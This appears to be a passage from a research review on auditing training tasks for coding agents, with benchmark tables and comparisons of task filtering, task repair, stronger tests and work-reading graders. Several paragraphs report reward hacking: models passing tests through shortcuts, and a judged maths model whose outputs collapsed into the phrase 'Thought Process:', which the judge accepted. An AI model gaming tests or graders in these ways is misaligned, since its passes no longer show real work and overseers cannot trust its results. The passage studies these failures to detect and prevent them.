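Removing tasks that reject correct fixes improved results in that comparison. Each training set had 512 tasks, and the original and audited sets were about equally difficult. The table gives scores on tasks from projects that were not in the training data, averaged over three training runs.

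| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Three runs is a small sample, and on each benchmark the weakest run on audited tasks scored below the best run on original tasks. But averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no clear benefit, which fits the finding that those tasks hardly affect the model. The audited set also contained never-solved tasks that were solvable, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of removing unfair tests.

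The Qwen Team filtered its training tasks with an agent that judges each task by reading the description and tests, and can run code in the repository. The agent was better at recognising a clear description than at telling whether the tests matched it (F1 scores of 91 and 81, where 100 means no errors). Training on the filtered tasks raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark but made little difference on SWE-Bench Verified.

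**Clearer task text** can fix some tasks that a filter would discard. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirements to the descriptions and changed the tests in only one task. The untrained model then solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. Adding one sentence to moto-4846 raised its passes from zero to seven. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the checks for leaked solutions and remaining flaws, and only 42 repaired tasks were in the audited training set, so most of the gain in the table must come from removing and replacing tasks. SWE-rebench V2 automatically supplies the names and signatures that the tests use, but its creators have not yet measured the effect on training.

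**Graders that read the work** can correct errors in test results. The Qwen Team's monitor reads the record of each attempt. With the monitor, the share of attempts that passed by using a shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The total pass rate fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The same monitor decided which passes used shortcuts, so any it missed would make the improvement look larger than it was.

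That monitor takes rewards away from suspicious passes. Overly specific tests can reject correct solutions, so they call for a second check on failures instead. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which does this for maths by having a small model review only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6 percent slower. For a repository task, the reviewer would have to judge a whole patch, and a model in training could learn to write patches that the reviewer accepts but that don't solve the task. In one maths experiment with a language model as the judge, 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer.

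**Stronger tests** address false acceptances, but the results so far are mixed. Liu and colleagues report that strengthening loose tests improved scores on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing, but detected no change in scores. New tests also need auditing. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues had to correct their new tests for 53 of the 500 Verified tasks because the tests required details of the reference fix.

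Auditing a training set is affordable. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on language models, most of it to confirm suspicions by running code. A single reading by Claude matched the final verdict on 91 percent of tasks, and one by GPT on 95 percent, but nobody has tested whether a training set filtered by a single reading works as well as one filtered by the full audit.
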